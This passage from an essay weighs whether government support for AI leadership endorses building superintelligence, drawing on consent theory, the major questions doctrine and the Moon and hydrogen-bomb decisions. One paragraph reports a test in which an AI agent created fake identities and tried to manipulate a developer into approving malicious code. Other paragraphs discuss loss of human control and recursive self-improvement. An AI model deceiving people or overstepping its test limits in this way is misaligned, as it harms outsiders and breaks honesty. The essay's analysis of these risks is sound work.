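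Ball objected to the statement because he could not see how existing research would continue if developers first had to prove superintelligence safe. He also thought that enforcing such a rule worldwide would require a body with dangerous powers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said his big concern about early efforts to govern AI was locking in a bad arrangement. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reads it as a declaration of principle whose details can come later. He rejects the idea that the only choices are a global authority and building superintelligence as soon as possible.

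This dispute matters a great deal for a ban but much less for the narrow reading, which is compatible with letting people build superintelligence without official endorsement. Someone can agree with Ball that a rule of prior approval would be unworkable and still deny that Trump's orders approve of superintelligence. The printing press spread without a government first endorsing it, and it would be strange to conclude from its spread that governments had endorsed it. However, the narrow reading on its own gives the companies no reason to stop.

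Even as an interpretation of official statements, the case needs a reason why general support for AI leadership would exclude superintelligence. One reason is the likely loss of control. A government that wants its country to lead presumably also wants to keep governing it, and wants its successors to be able to change the policy. If superintelligence would probably make that impossible, building it conflicts with something the endorsement presupposes. This is a better reason than officials' failure to mention superintelligence or the size of the project, since governments have often backed enormous undertakings in general terms.

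How much this excludes depends on facts still in dispute. If developers could show that people would reliably keep control of a superintelligence, the conflict would mostly disappear, although Lazar and Pascal would expect people to surrender control voluntarily. The conflict is slight for AGI on the median-human definition, so the narrow reading gives much weaker grounds for objecting to a government that keeps backing each new model until one reaches that level.

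## The case that developers need no official backing for the goal

Even if no government has endorsed building AGI or superintelligence, a developer can reply that it never asked for an endorsement. It might argue that it is free to pursue any lawful aim, or that AGI is not a separate step in the development of AI, so a government has nothing separate to approve.

### The liberty argument

In a liberal state, people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and those who want to forbid something have to give reasons. A chemist, for example, needs no mandate to look for a better glue. US federal law does not forbid building AGI, so on this argument developers do not need voters to authorise it either.

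In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This principle supports the case that developers need no official backing. Narayanan and Kapoor count the belief that AI could escape human control among these controversial beliefs. They therefore distinguish requiring licences for certain models, which restricts freedom, from publicly funding defences against AI, which does not.

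Masley objects to majority control even over unpopular products. He thinks a product that a quarter of the public likes and half hates should obviously still be allowed to exist.

These are arguments against restricting developers, so they apply to the objection that the companies had no right to start, but not to the objections that the companies are acting wrongly or that the public should now decide whether the work may go on.

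The liberty argument is also weaker when a project puts other people at serious risk without their consent. The chemist is not allowed to store explosives in a block of flats. Masley accepts this limit. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and he strongly agrees with critics who object to "huge (including existential) risks that citizens never signed up for".

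AI can put outsiders at risk before a company releases it. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that during an unusually permissive test of its hacking abilities, an Anthropic agent had created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. No known harm resulted, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), but OpenAI and Anthropic models had already reached real systems in several other tests.

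In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is a normal technology. He accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers can emerge without even its developers foreseeing them, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They say a restriction needs more justification if it anticipates harm that has not happened, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

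Encryption is a good precedent for a tool that criminals might misuse, but not for an agent that acts against outsiders while its developer is testing it, because then the developer is directly responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary liability law covers such cases. But liability works only for harms that a company can pay for, and no payment would make up for a permanent loss of control. They also think nobody can give a well-founded probability for such a catastrophe, since there is no record of similar events. That doesn't clearly favour the developers, because people who bear a risk can reasonably complain that nobody can tell them how large it is.

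### When the state helps

The liberty argument assumes that a company asks only to be left alone. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of a race to AGI, through investment, executive authority and a failure to regulate. The failure to regulate is consistent with the assumption, because it only permits companies to act. Using roads and courts that are open to everyone doesn't oblige a company to justify its goals either.

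Officials do need a public reason to give a developer special help, such as federal land, priority access to electricity, a large contract or protection from lawsuits, because such help uses public resources or powers. Trump's order of December 2025, for instance, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Developers benefit from such help even if they claim no public mandate for their goal.

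Governments have paid for broad progress in AI before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which AI Now calls a failure on its own terms. AI Now can judge it that way only because the programme stated its goals. Public help for today's developers is harder to judge this way if officials never said whether AGI was part of what they were paying for.

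A developer might reply that its data centres mostly run ordinary products, and that the government's help is for those. This defence of the help is fair, but it makes the scope of the endorsement matter again. If officials gave land and power to make the country more competitive, a company that uses them to build superintelligence has to show that this purpose covers superintelligence.

### The continuity argument

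*AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Snake Oil, 2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and the weapon quickly changed world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor think no particular level of AI ability has special significance, and they expect AGI's effects to come over decades as people adopt the technology. Electric generators, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should not treat a company's announcement that it has built AGI as a reason to act.

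The inclusion argument also relies on smooth progress, but uses it to extend the endorsement of AI leadership to AGI. Under the continuity argument, the question of endorsement does not arise. If AGI is not a distinct event, there is no separate step for a government to approve, just as there was none in the move from slow computers to fast ones. Narayanan and Kapoor were not writing about official endorsements, but this conclusion follows naturally from their view.

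Narayanan and Kapoor would have the public control how people use AI. Their 2025 essay distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what its surroundings allow it to do. A hospital can decide whether a model may choose treatments, and a regulator can decide whether driverless cars may use the streets. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast developers could expand each round of testing. Cruise lost its licence, which they consider a big part of why it fell behind its safer rival Waymo. On this view, a society approves advanced AI through many small decisions about its use and never needs to vote on AGI.

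This argument holds only if the risks arise after those decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, renamed AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The incident with the Anthropic agent, however, happened during testing. They could reply that letting a model contact real people counts as deployment, but then the company alone decides when deployment begins. By 2026 they had also acknowledged that an attacker can do harm with AI before organisations adopt it.

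They make the bolder claim that superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is an incoherent idea. They argue that humans have always extended their abilities with tools, so AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and they expect it to far outperform such people in only a few kinds of real-world task. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI that raised more money for charity than human fundraisers would not refute the prediction about persuasion, since people often give willingly.

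Even if the concept of superintelligence is incoherent, so that nobody can build it and no government can sensibly endorse it, a company can still spend billions of dollars trying, and a government can endorse the attempt. The attempt could also produce a dangerous system that does not meet anyone's definition of superintelligence.

### Why people draw thresholds anyway

OpenAI and Microsoft once wrote AGI into a contract, which is odd if AGI marks no separate step. According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, their agreement from 2019 allowed OpenAI's board to declare that it had achieved AGI, which would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. In April 2026 the companies replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032. AI Now reports that they also defined AGI financially, as AI that could create $100 billion in profits. Narayanan and Kapoor can explain this fairly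 well, because developers have strong commercial reasons to announce a milestone, and the companies ended up preferring a date, which is much easier to recognise than AGI.

Legislators who define superintelligence in order to ban it have no product to promote. Someone who argues that AI capabilities increase continuously can reply that a line on a smooth scale is a useful convention, like the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers. This explains thresholds well, but it gives up the conclusion that there is nothing to approve, because a legislature that can draw a line to prohibit systems beyond it can also draw one to approve them.

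Gradual progress may also lead to an outcome that people would want a say in. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, reads Narayanan as expecting steady progress over a few decades towards AGI or something very like it, which could replace humans in much of what they do. The writer thinks "normal" is the wrong word for that. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to say what comes after the world they describe, and compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could not have predicted electricity. Their modesty is sensible, but it means their argument for continuity applies least to the most advanced systems.

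They also say that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves, might break the continuity. They doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because many limits on AI lie outside the system's own design. But they grant that it could bring sudden changes, and they want early warning of it. They concede in a newsletter footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

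Developers are openly working towards recursive self-improvement. Axios reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, left to lead work on it at OpenAI, and that the company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes AI that can build itself as a major development in the history of technology, and warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. A researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026) says today's systems have not reached it, because people still choose which code to improve and AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Someone can therefore agree that AGI is not a milestone and still ask whether any government has approved building AI that builds its own successors.

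### Superintelligence as a distraction

Other writers think discussion of AGI and superintelligence draws attention away from harm that AI does now. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that it turns questions about corporate accountability and lost jobs into abstract puzzles about machine minds. He contrasts a hypothetical superintelligence with the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm already directs. His evidence includes President Biden's executive order on AI, which mentioned discrimination and labour but placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything can justify almost any sacrifice. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* takes a more optimistic position but also warns that fears of extinction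 could drown out more sober public debate.

If they are right, legislators might do better to spend their time on workplace surveillance than on what an official endorsement covers. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity argument does not extend to laws on the present harms of AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs, so it gives no reason to neglect them.

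But this is poor support for developers who want to proceed without public approval. O'Sullivan complains that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they "stop asking whether it should be built", and he wants them to ask. Present and future concerns also overlap, because developers pursuing AGI use land, power and public money today. O'Sullivan describes the air pollution from Elon Musk's AI company in a largely Black neighbourhood of Memphis. Residents who ask what public purpose justifies the pollution need to know whether the government wanted competitive AI products or a superintelligence.

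### Trustees and delegates

A developer could also argue that it doesn't need voters' approval because elected officials can decide for them. On the delegate model of representation, officials carry out their constituents' instructions, so a policy that voters never considered has weak authority. On the trustee model, voters choose officials for their judgement and leave them to use it. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee model in 1774, in a speech to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament. He said that a representative owes voters his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

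The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that neither model is enough alone. An official who merely follows orders is not fully acting for people, while one who regularly ignores their wishes is hardly representing them. She defined political representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Officials may go against public opinion, but they then owe the public an explanation of why this serves its interests.

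Trusteeship is a good answer to the complaint that nobody voted for AGI. Congress could adopt AGI as a national goal even if no candidate had mentioned it, and that decision might satisfy Lazar and Pascal's demand for a democratic green light. But Burke asked voters to defer to a representative who had heard the arguments and reached a judgement. If officials endorsed AI leadership without considering whether it should include superintelligence, they made no judgement about superintelligence that voters could defer to.

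Leaving an industry alone can be a decision. If Congress debated a ban on superintelligence and voted it down, its members would have used their judgement in Burke's sense, but only to permit superintelligence. A bill that never reaches a vote is much weaker evidence of their judgement, since bills fail to advance for many reasons. Officials might also have a general policy of not interfering with new technology, but this repeats the liberty argument and has the same difficulty with risks to other people.

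Pitkin's demand for responsiveness also requires a decision that voters can identify. Burke supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics against the wishes of many in Bristol, and he gave up his seat in 1780 when he saw he would lose the election. Voters could hold him to account because they knew what he had done.

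## How to decide what an endorsement covers

People who disagree about whether backing AI leadership includes building superintelligence are mostly reading the same few presidential orders, but they differ over how to work out an endorsement's scope. Those who think it is included consider what leading in AI will come to require. Those who deny it consider what officials had in mind, or how drastic a step building superintelligence would be. Developers who say they need no backing face the same question once they accept special help from the state.

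### Wanting to win without wanting superintelligence

After verbs such as "want" and "believe", replacing one name with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Philosophers call this referential opacity. In the Greek myth, Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, but it would be wrong to say that he wanted to marry his mother, because he didn't know Jocasta was his mother. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but doesn't believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* describes a thirsty person who wants water but not H2O, because he thinks H2O is a kind of rat poison.

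Someone can likewise want to win the AI race without wanting superintelligence, even if winning requires it. The shortest version of the necessity argument therefore fails. It says that the president wants dominance and dominance requires superintelligence, so the president wants superintelligence. This kind of inference can fail even when the two things are identical, and winning the race is not identical to building superintelligence. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta without wanting to marry his mother, although they were the same person.

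Some philosophers, following Nathan Salmon, think the failure is an illusion. On their view, Oedipus did want to marry his mother, and it only sounds wrong to say so. Even if they are right, this would not help a developer much. Oedipus never accepted the idea of marrying his mother, and a claim to official backing is worth little if the officials never accepted the idea they supposedly backed.

Opacity affects descriptions of what people want, but not descriptions of what they do. Oedipus didn't want to marry his mother, but he did so when he married Jocasta. In the same way, a government that pays for a project has paid for superintelligence if the project produces it, whatever officials wanted. So "the government is backing superintelligence" can be true of where the money goes even if no official has that aim. A critic who blames the government may need to show only where the money went,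 but a developer that claims the government's approval has to show what officials were willing to accept.

Oedipus also had the excuse of ignorance, which American officials may lack. They have heard from many people who think the race ends in superintelligence, and some may believe it. But a person can endorse an end, and know that it requires a certain means, without endorsing the means. Suppose parents want their daughter to win a national swimming title, and then learn that every recent champion took steroids and that she has no chance without them. They have not thereby agreed to steroids, and may well decide that she should swim for fun.

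Immanuel Kant held that a rational person who wills an end also wills any indispensable means within their power. If he was right, the parents can't consistently keep aiming for the title while refusing the steroids, but they can give up the title. A government that came to accept Aschenbrenner's forecast would have a similar choice between building superintelligence and giving up on dominance. Its earlier commitment to dominance doesn't settle that choice, because it may have made the commitment without knowing that dominance would require superintelligence.

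But the parents can't complain that nobody asked them about early-morning training, because wanting a swimming title covers that. Endorsing a goal therefore covers some of the means of reaching it, and a method of judging scope has to separate ordinary means from those that need their own approval.

### Private intentions and public evidence

Philosophers of consent have worked on a very similar problem. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) defines the scope of someone's consent as the range of actions that the person permits by consenting, and asks what determines that range. In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard gives the example of telling a friend that she may stay in your summer house while you are away. May she bring her partner, or her dog?

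On what Dougherty calls the mental account, your consent covers the dog only if you intend it to. This account is attractive because consent gives people control over what others may do to them, and that control would be poor if they could decide whether to consent but not what they were consenting to. Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend a view of this kind in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. They hold that consent is a mental attitude that exists whether or not anyone else learns of it. The successful communication account also requires your friend to have understood your intention correctly.

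Dougherty rejects both accounts because people can be mistaken about the facts. Suppose you tell a friend "Please, bring your dog!" believing she has a golden retriever, when she has a Labrador. You intended to admit a golden retriever that doesn't exist, but she may surely bring the Labrador. This seems true even if you privately wanted no Labradors in the house, because what you said in public takes priority over what you were thinking.

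Dougherty's own account relies on evidence. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes his Due Diligence Principle, which sets three conditions for your consent to cover an action. First, you must have given consent and not withdrawn it. Second, the available reliable evidence must sufficiently support the interpretation that you intended your consent to apply to the action. Third, the evidence the other person would have after making the inquiries they ought to make must also sufficiently support that interpretation. Evidence here includes conventions, past dealings and what people know about your preferences, and none of these automatically outranks the rest. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what would happen if the other person got it wrong.

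An evidence-based account suits governments better than the mental account. A president signs an order so that agencies, companies and citizens can act on it, and they have no access to his private thoughts. The duty to inquire also clearly applies, since a company about to build superintelligence in the country's name could ask the White House whether the country wanted it. A vague answer would not be enough evidence for a step with such large consequences.

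Ichikawa objects that Dougherty merges two questions, whether someone consented and whether other people had good evidence of it. He takes up Dougherty's example of a patient who agrees in faltering English to a procedure, here a biopsy. On Dougherty's principle, the consent covers the biopsy only once the doctor has investigated further, even if the patient has said nothing more in the meantime, which Ichikawa finds strange. He thinks the patient may have consented from the start, in which case a doctor who fails to check is careless but does have consent. The objection is a good one for patients, whose unclear wishes are still theirs to act on, but it is weaker for presidents, because a president's unspoken wish for superintelligence is not yet an act of government.

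Woodard's complaint is more serious here. She thinks the principle gives people little guidance in real disputes, because those who disagree about the scope of consent will also disagree about which evidence a reasonable person must accept. Supporters and opponents of AGI would disagree in this way. The comparison with consent is also limited, because consent releases someone from a duty, as when it makes a guest of someone who would otherwise be trespassing, while AI companies were already legally free to pursue AGI before any president spoke of dominance. Dougherty's account therefore helps with interpreting an endorsement, but not with deciding whether the companies needed one.

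### Wording, intention, purpose and foreseeability

Sorting the evidence by kind makes Woodard's problem a little easier, because people can then see which kind they disagree about. This leads to five tests of an endorsement's scope, most of which lawyers already use in some form.

Under the wording test, an endorsement covers what its words ordinarily mean. Judges usually start with ordinary meaning when they read a statute. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a law that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency also lets him impose tariffs. Six justices said no, and according to the law firm Venable (2026), a majority agreed that the phrase could not include a power to tax. The test works less well on broad phrases such as "global AI dominance", which neither mentions superintelligence nor rules it out. Officials can also give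 a familiar term their own meaning, as the US executive branch now does with "Super Intelligence".

Under the intention test, which comes from the mental account, an endorsement covers what the person giving it meant it to cover. The test avoids attributing to people support they didn't mean to give. But outsiders have to guess at intentions, and an official who never thought about superintelligence didn't intend to include or exclude it. The test is harder to apply to governments because so many people take part in their decisions. The drafter of a strategy may hope for something that the president who issues it has never considered, as may have happened with Ball and the AI Action Plan, and hundreds of legislators can vote for the same text for incompatible reasons.

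If officials gave reasons for their endorsement, one can apply the purpose test, which means asking what would serve those reasons. English judges set out an early version in Heydon's Case of 1584, saying that to interpret a statute one should find the defect Parliament was trying to remedy. The test is useful for inventions that nobody had in mind, because a reason can apply to things its author never imagined. But it often depends on a forecast. A superintelligence that people reliably controlled might promote the flourishing, competitiveness and security that Trump gave as his reasons for AI dominance, while one that escaped their control would probably defeat all three. People who disagree about which is more likely will therefore reach different answers.

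Foreseeability is a test from the law of negligence, which holds people responsible for harm they should have foreseen. Applied to endorsements, it counts whatever the endorser could reasonably have expected to follow. This stops officials from avoiding responsibility by choosing not to think about a policy's consequences. However, the test is a much better measure of responsibility than of approval. A transport minister who opens a motorway can be nearly certain that people will die on it, but that doesn't mean she endorsed the deaths. The test is more useful for ruling things out, since it is hard to claim that someone backed something they could not have expected, unless they knowingly backed whatever might come.

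### Large steps and clear words

Under the magnitude test, a larger step needs clearer words of approval. American courts apply a rule of this kind, the major questions doctrine, to federal agencies. An agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance has to point to clear authorisation from Congress, and a general phrase in a statute is not enough.

The Supreme Court applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to base emission limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". Under President Obama, the agency had interpreted "system" to include moving electricity generation across the country from coal to gas, wind and solar. Chief Justice John Roberts granted that the word could have this meaning, but thought that almost anything could count as a "system" out of context.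 He concluded that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted to give the agency so much power over the country's energy supply.

Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress had deliberately chosen a broad word so that the agency could deal with problems legislators did not foresee. Someone who thinks AI leadership includes superintelligence can similarly argue that officials may have chosen "leadership" and "dominance" because those words set no upper limit. This is a fair point about people who legislate for the long term, but it is less convincing about words that politicians also use as slogans.

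A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the court used the doctrine against President Biden's cancellation of about $430 billion in student loans. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett used an example to explain why she thought the doctrine was common sense. She imagined a parent who goes away for the weekend, gives the babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days of rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the trip might fit the literal instruction but hardly a reasonable understanding of it. She added that other evidence could change the answer, such as tickets to the park that the parent had left on the counter.

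Context like the tickets matters for AI as well. A parent who knowingly hired a babysitter famous for amusement-park trips would have less reason to complain about one, and the AI companies had said they aimed to build AGI or superintelligence years before Trump called for dominance. But superintelligence is a much larger step than an amusement-park trip, which means spending money and losing some sleep. Superintelligence might permanently take decisions away from the people who gave the instruction.

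The latest major ruling in this line is *Learning Resources*, the tariff case. King, Farah and Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, describe how a doctrine that conservatives had used against environmental rules helped defeat a Republican president. The ruling has limited authority on this doctrine, the major questions doctrine, because only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in relying on it. They reasoned that Congress would not hand over its power to tax in general language. According to Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources v. Trump*, Kagan and two colleagues agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but declined to join that part of the opinion because an ordinary reading of the statute was enough for them. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* says the conservative majority split over the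 doctrine.

Roberts also rejected the government's claim that the doctrine should not apply to emergencies or foreign affairs, an argument that defenders of the AI race might want to borrow. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports his reply that courts should, if anything, be sceptical when a president cites an emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress. By the same reasoning, competition with China would not excuse officials from speaking clearly about superintelligence. But his reply is also in the part of the opinion that only three justices supported.

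Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional role, so a president or agency without a clear statement loses even if the best reading of the statute supports them. Barrett treats the size of a claimed power as part of the context that any sensible reader considers. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation concludes that most of the court, and perhaps everyone except Gorsuch, now supports her approach. Her approach also suits endorsements better, because Gorsuch demands clear words to stop others from taking over Congress's lawmaking power, and a president who merely states a national goal takes nothing from Congress. It also fits Dougherty's view that more evidence is necessary when a misunderstanding would do more damage.

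Either way, the doctrine is only an analogy here. It governs the powers that agencies and presidents claim under statutes. It doesn't apply to speeches or to the aims of private companies, and a court would not use it to decide whether Trump's orders approve of superintelligence.

The test's main weakness is that nobody has fixed how large a major question must be. According to *Major questions doctrine gets shape* (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026), after an earlier ruling the doctrine seemed available at any time, since "just about everything is a major question". AI also raises the opposite problem, because models improve in small steps and no single step may be large enough to need approval. The companies' own announcements partly solve this problem. When a company announces that it is building superintelligence, it identifies the large step, so critics don't have to find the exact model that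 achieves that aim before asking whether a government endorsed it.

### Kennedy asks for the Moon

On 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human in space, President John F. Kennedy told Congress that it was time for the United States to "take a clearly leading role in space achievement" (the text is in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*). He also asked Congress to commit the nation to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out, rather than leaving NASA to work out what leadership required. He said his new space proposals would cost $531 million in the first year and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion more over the next five years.

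The wording test is easy to apply because Kennedy specified the destination, the crew's safe return and a deadline. His intentions were more mixed. According to NASA's account, he was under pressure after Gagarin's flight and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and he wanted a contest the United States had a good chance of winning. In a meeting he recorded in November 1962, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that he was "not that interested in space". His commitment still covered a Moon landing, even if he wanted a victory over the Soviet Union and would have taken it in any field, because public words take priority over private thoughts, as in the Labrador case.

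Kennedy's stated purpose was to win a worldwide struggle "between freedom and tyranny", and he hoped to do so by impressing people who were choosing between the two systems. Many other feats, such as a large space station, could have served that purpose, so the purpose alone did not show whether the United States had committed itself to the Moon. The burdens were foreseeable, because Kennedy warned Congress that the programme would take scientists, materials and money away from other important work, and he mentioned the danger to the first crew. Members who voted for the money could not later claim they had not been told, though he admitted that nobody could predict "what the ultimate meaning will be of mastery of space".

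In the same speech, Kennedy adjusted his words to the size of each request. He spent a single sentence asking for $50 million for communications satellites, to "make the most of our present leadership". For the Moon, he asked every citizen and every member of Congress to consider the matter carefully, and said it would be better not to go at all than to go half way. He evidently thought that satellites were a normal part of leading in space and that the Moon needed its own decision.

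Kennedy may have named the Moon explicitly because he needed Congress to appropriate billions of dollars and had to say what the money was for. A developer with private investors has no such need, so the speech is weak evidence that leadership in space would have excluded the Moon if someone else had been paying. In September 1969, after the Moon landing, a group under Vice President Spiro Agnew gave President Richard Nixon several plans that included sending people to Mars. The country still wanted to lead in space, but Nixon treated Mars as a new question and did not adopt the goal.

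### The hydrogen bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder precedent, because the government already supported superiority in them and did not want to discuss the next step in public. In a July 1949 letter, published in the State Department's records, President Harry Truman ordered a review of a proposed "sharp acceleration" of the atomic weapons programme. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb the following month. In October, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson said the American lead was still "enough to be decisive if we continue at our present pace", according to the Grey River Argus' *Atomic War Precautions in U.S.A* (1949). Officials then had to decide whether staying ahead included building the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that would use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

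The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the weapons programme, normally approved new types of weapon itself after consulting the Defense Department, but it made an exception for the Super. In November 1949 its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum explaining that the commissioners considered it their duty to put the problem before him because the weapon's destructive possibilities were so great and the implications of either choice so far-reaching (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs, Foreign Economic Policy*). They expected a Super to release between 100 and 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. In effect, the commissioners applied the magnitude test more than 70 years before the Supreme Court applied its own version by name in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

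The commission's scientific advisers had already made much the same distinction. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and high-priority studies of how to produce more bomb material. Its members wanted a stronger arsenal, but none of the eight who attended would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super, and six of them described it as "in a totally different category from an atomic bomb".

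The committee strongly favoured the booster programme, which aimed to use a little fusion to increase the power of an ordinary atomic bomb. Its members accepted fusion as an improvement to a weapon the commission already had. Most of them rejected a weapon whose makers could increase its power without inherent limit by adding more cheap deuterium. If officials had judged scope by the underlying technology, as people do when they describe AGI as simply better AI, they would have missed the distinction that mattered most to the people who understood the technology best.

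In his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York recalled that advocates of the Super thought it morally no different from any other weapon, and feared that giving it up would make the United States a second-class power. They had a point about scale, since the Hiroshima bomb had already been thousands of times as powerful as a large conventional bomb. The committee's better argument was that the Super's power had no upper limit, because one could always add more deuterium. A similar argument applies to AI that improves itself, though it is much less certain that such AI would have no upper limit.

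On the wording test, existing support for "atomic weapons" was loose enough to include the hydrogen bomb (the "Super"). Truman made use of this when he announced his decision on 31 January 1950, writing that he had told the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). His advisers had spent three months arguing about whether to begin, but a reader who had only that sentence would think he was continuing an existing policy.

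The intention test gives no single answer, because the commissioners were split. Lilienthal and two others advised against building the Super. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to first approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control of such weapons, then build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Anyone who claimed that "the government" had always meant superiority to include the Super would have to explain whose intentions counted.

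Lilienthal argued mainly from the policy's purpose. He fully accepted that purpose, writing that staying strong was "a firm part of our policy", and he listed several ways to achieve it, including aid to Europe and a growing stock of ordinary atomic bombs. But he found "no basis for a belief that the Superbomb would add to our strength". The commissioners estimated that by 1956 building Supers might not let the United States destroy much more territory in retaliation than continuing to build ordinary bombs would.

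The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) started from the same purpose but reached the opposite conclusion. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. Aschenbrenner later made the same necessity argument about superintelligence. But the Joint Chiefs used it to persuade Truman to make a new decision, and did not claim that the policy of superiority already covered building the weapon.

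Insiders could easily have foreseen the Super. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, reminded the president that scientists at Los Alamos had suggested it during the war. Most voters knew far less. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, everyone in the debate accepted Truman's insistence on keeping the issue's existence secret. A senator revealed it on television on 1 November 1949 (*The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, 2021), but no newspaper followed it up for nearly three weeks. So the foreseeability test gives different results for the commissioners and the public.

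This is a useful precedent for the narrow reading of AI leadership, because the officials who knew most about the policy of nuclear superiority did not think it had settled whether to build a far more powerful kind of weapon. But it is not a model of democratic approval. Some informed members of Congress had lobbied for the bomb, but neither Congress nor the voters had decided the question. Lilienthal and his allies wanted Truman to make his conclusion public along with some facts about the weapon, and even Dean and Strauss wanted him to announce any decision to build it. Truman briefly announced his decision. That day he also told Lilienthal that officials should release nothing further without his approval, according to NonProArchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023).

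Both precedents also differ from AI in who does the building. Only the government could build the Super, and only the government was paying for the Moon landing, so officials had to approve both. Private companies can pursue superintelligence for years without a president having to approve it. The separate decisions about the Moon and the Super show how officials understood their own aims, but they don't guarantee that officials will ever decide separately about superintelligence.

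Even when officials decide, they may end up with more than they approved. Truman formally told the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The advice that led to this instruction, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, had raised the question of whether a feasibility programme would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions" about stockpiling and using the weapon. Oppenheimer's committee had already warned that nobody could explore the weapon without developing and test-firing it. A government that agreed only to research on superintelligence would probably face the same problem, because the surest way to learn whether it can be built is to build it.

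## What government AI strategies name as their goal

In the introduction to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, three senior officials wrote that the United States had to win the AI race just as it had won the space race. Kennedy had given Congress a specific goal for the space race, landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely, but the officials named no comparably specific goal for AI. They wrote that whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem's size depends on how many people and companies build on a country's AI, so a country could win on those terms with systems much less capable than people.

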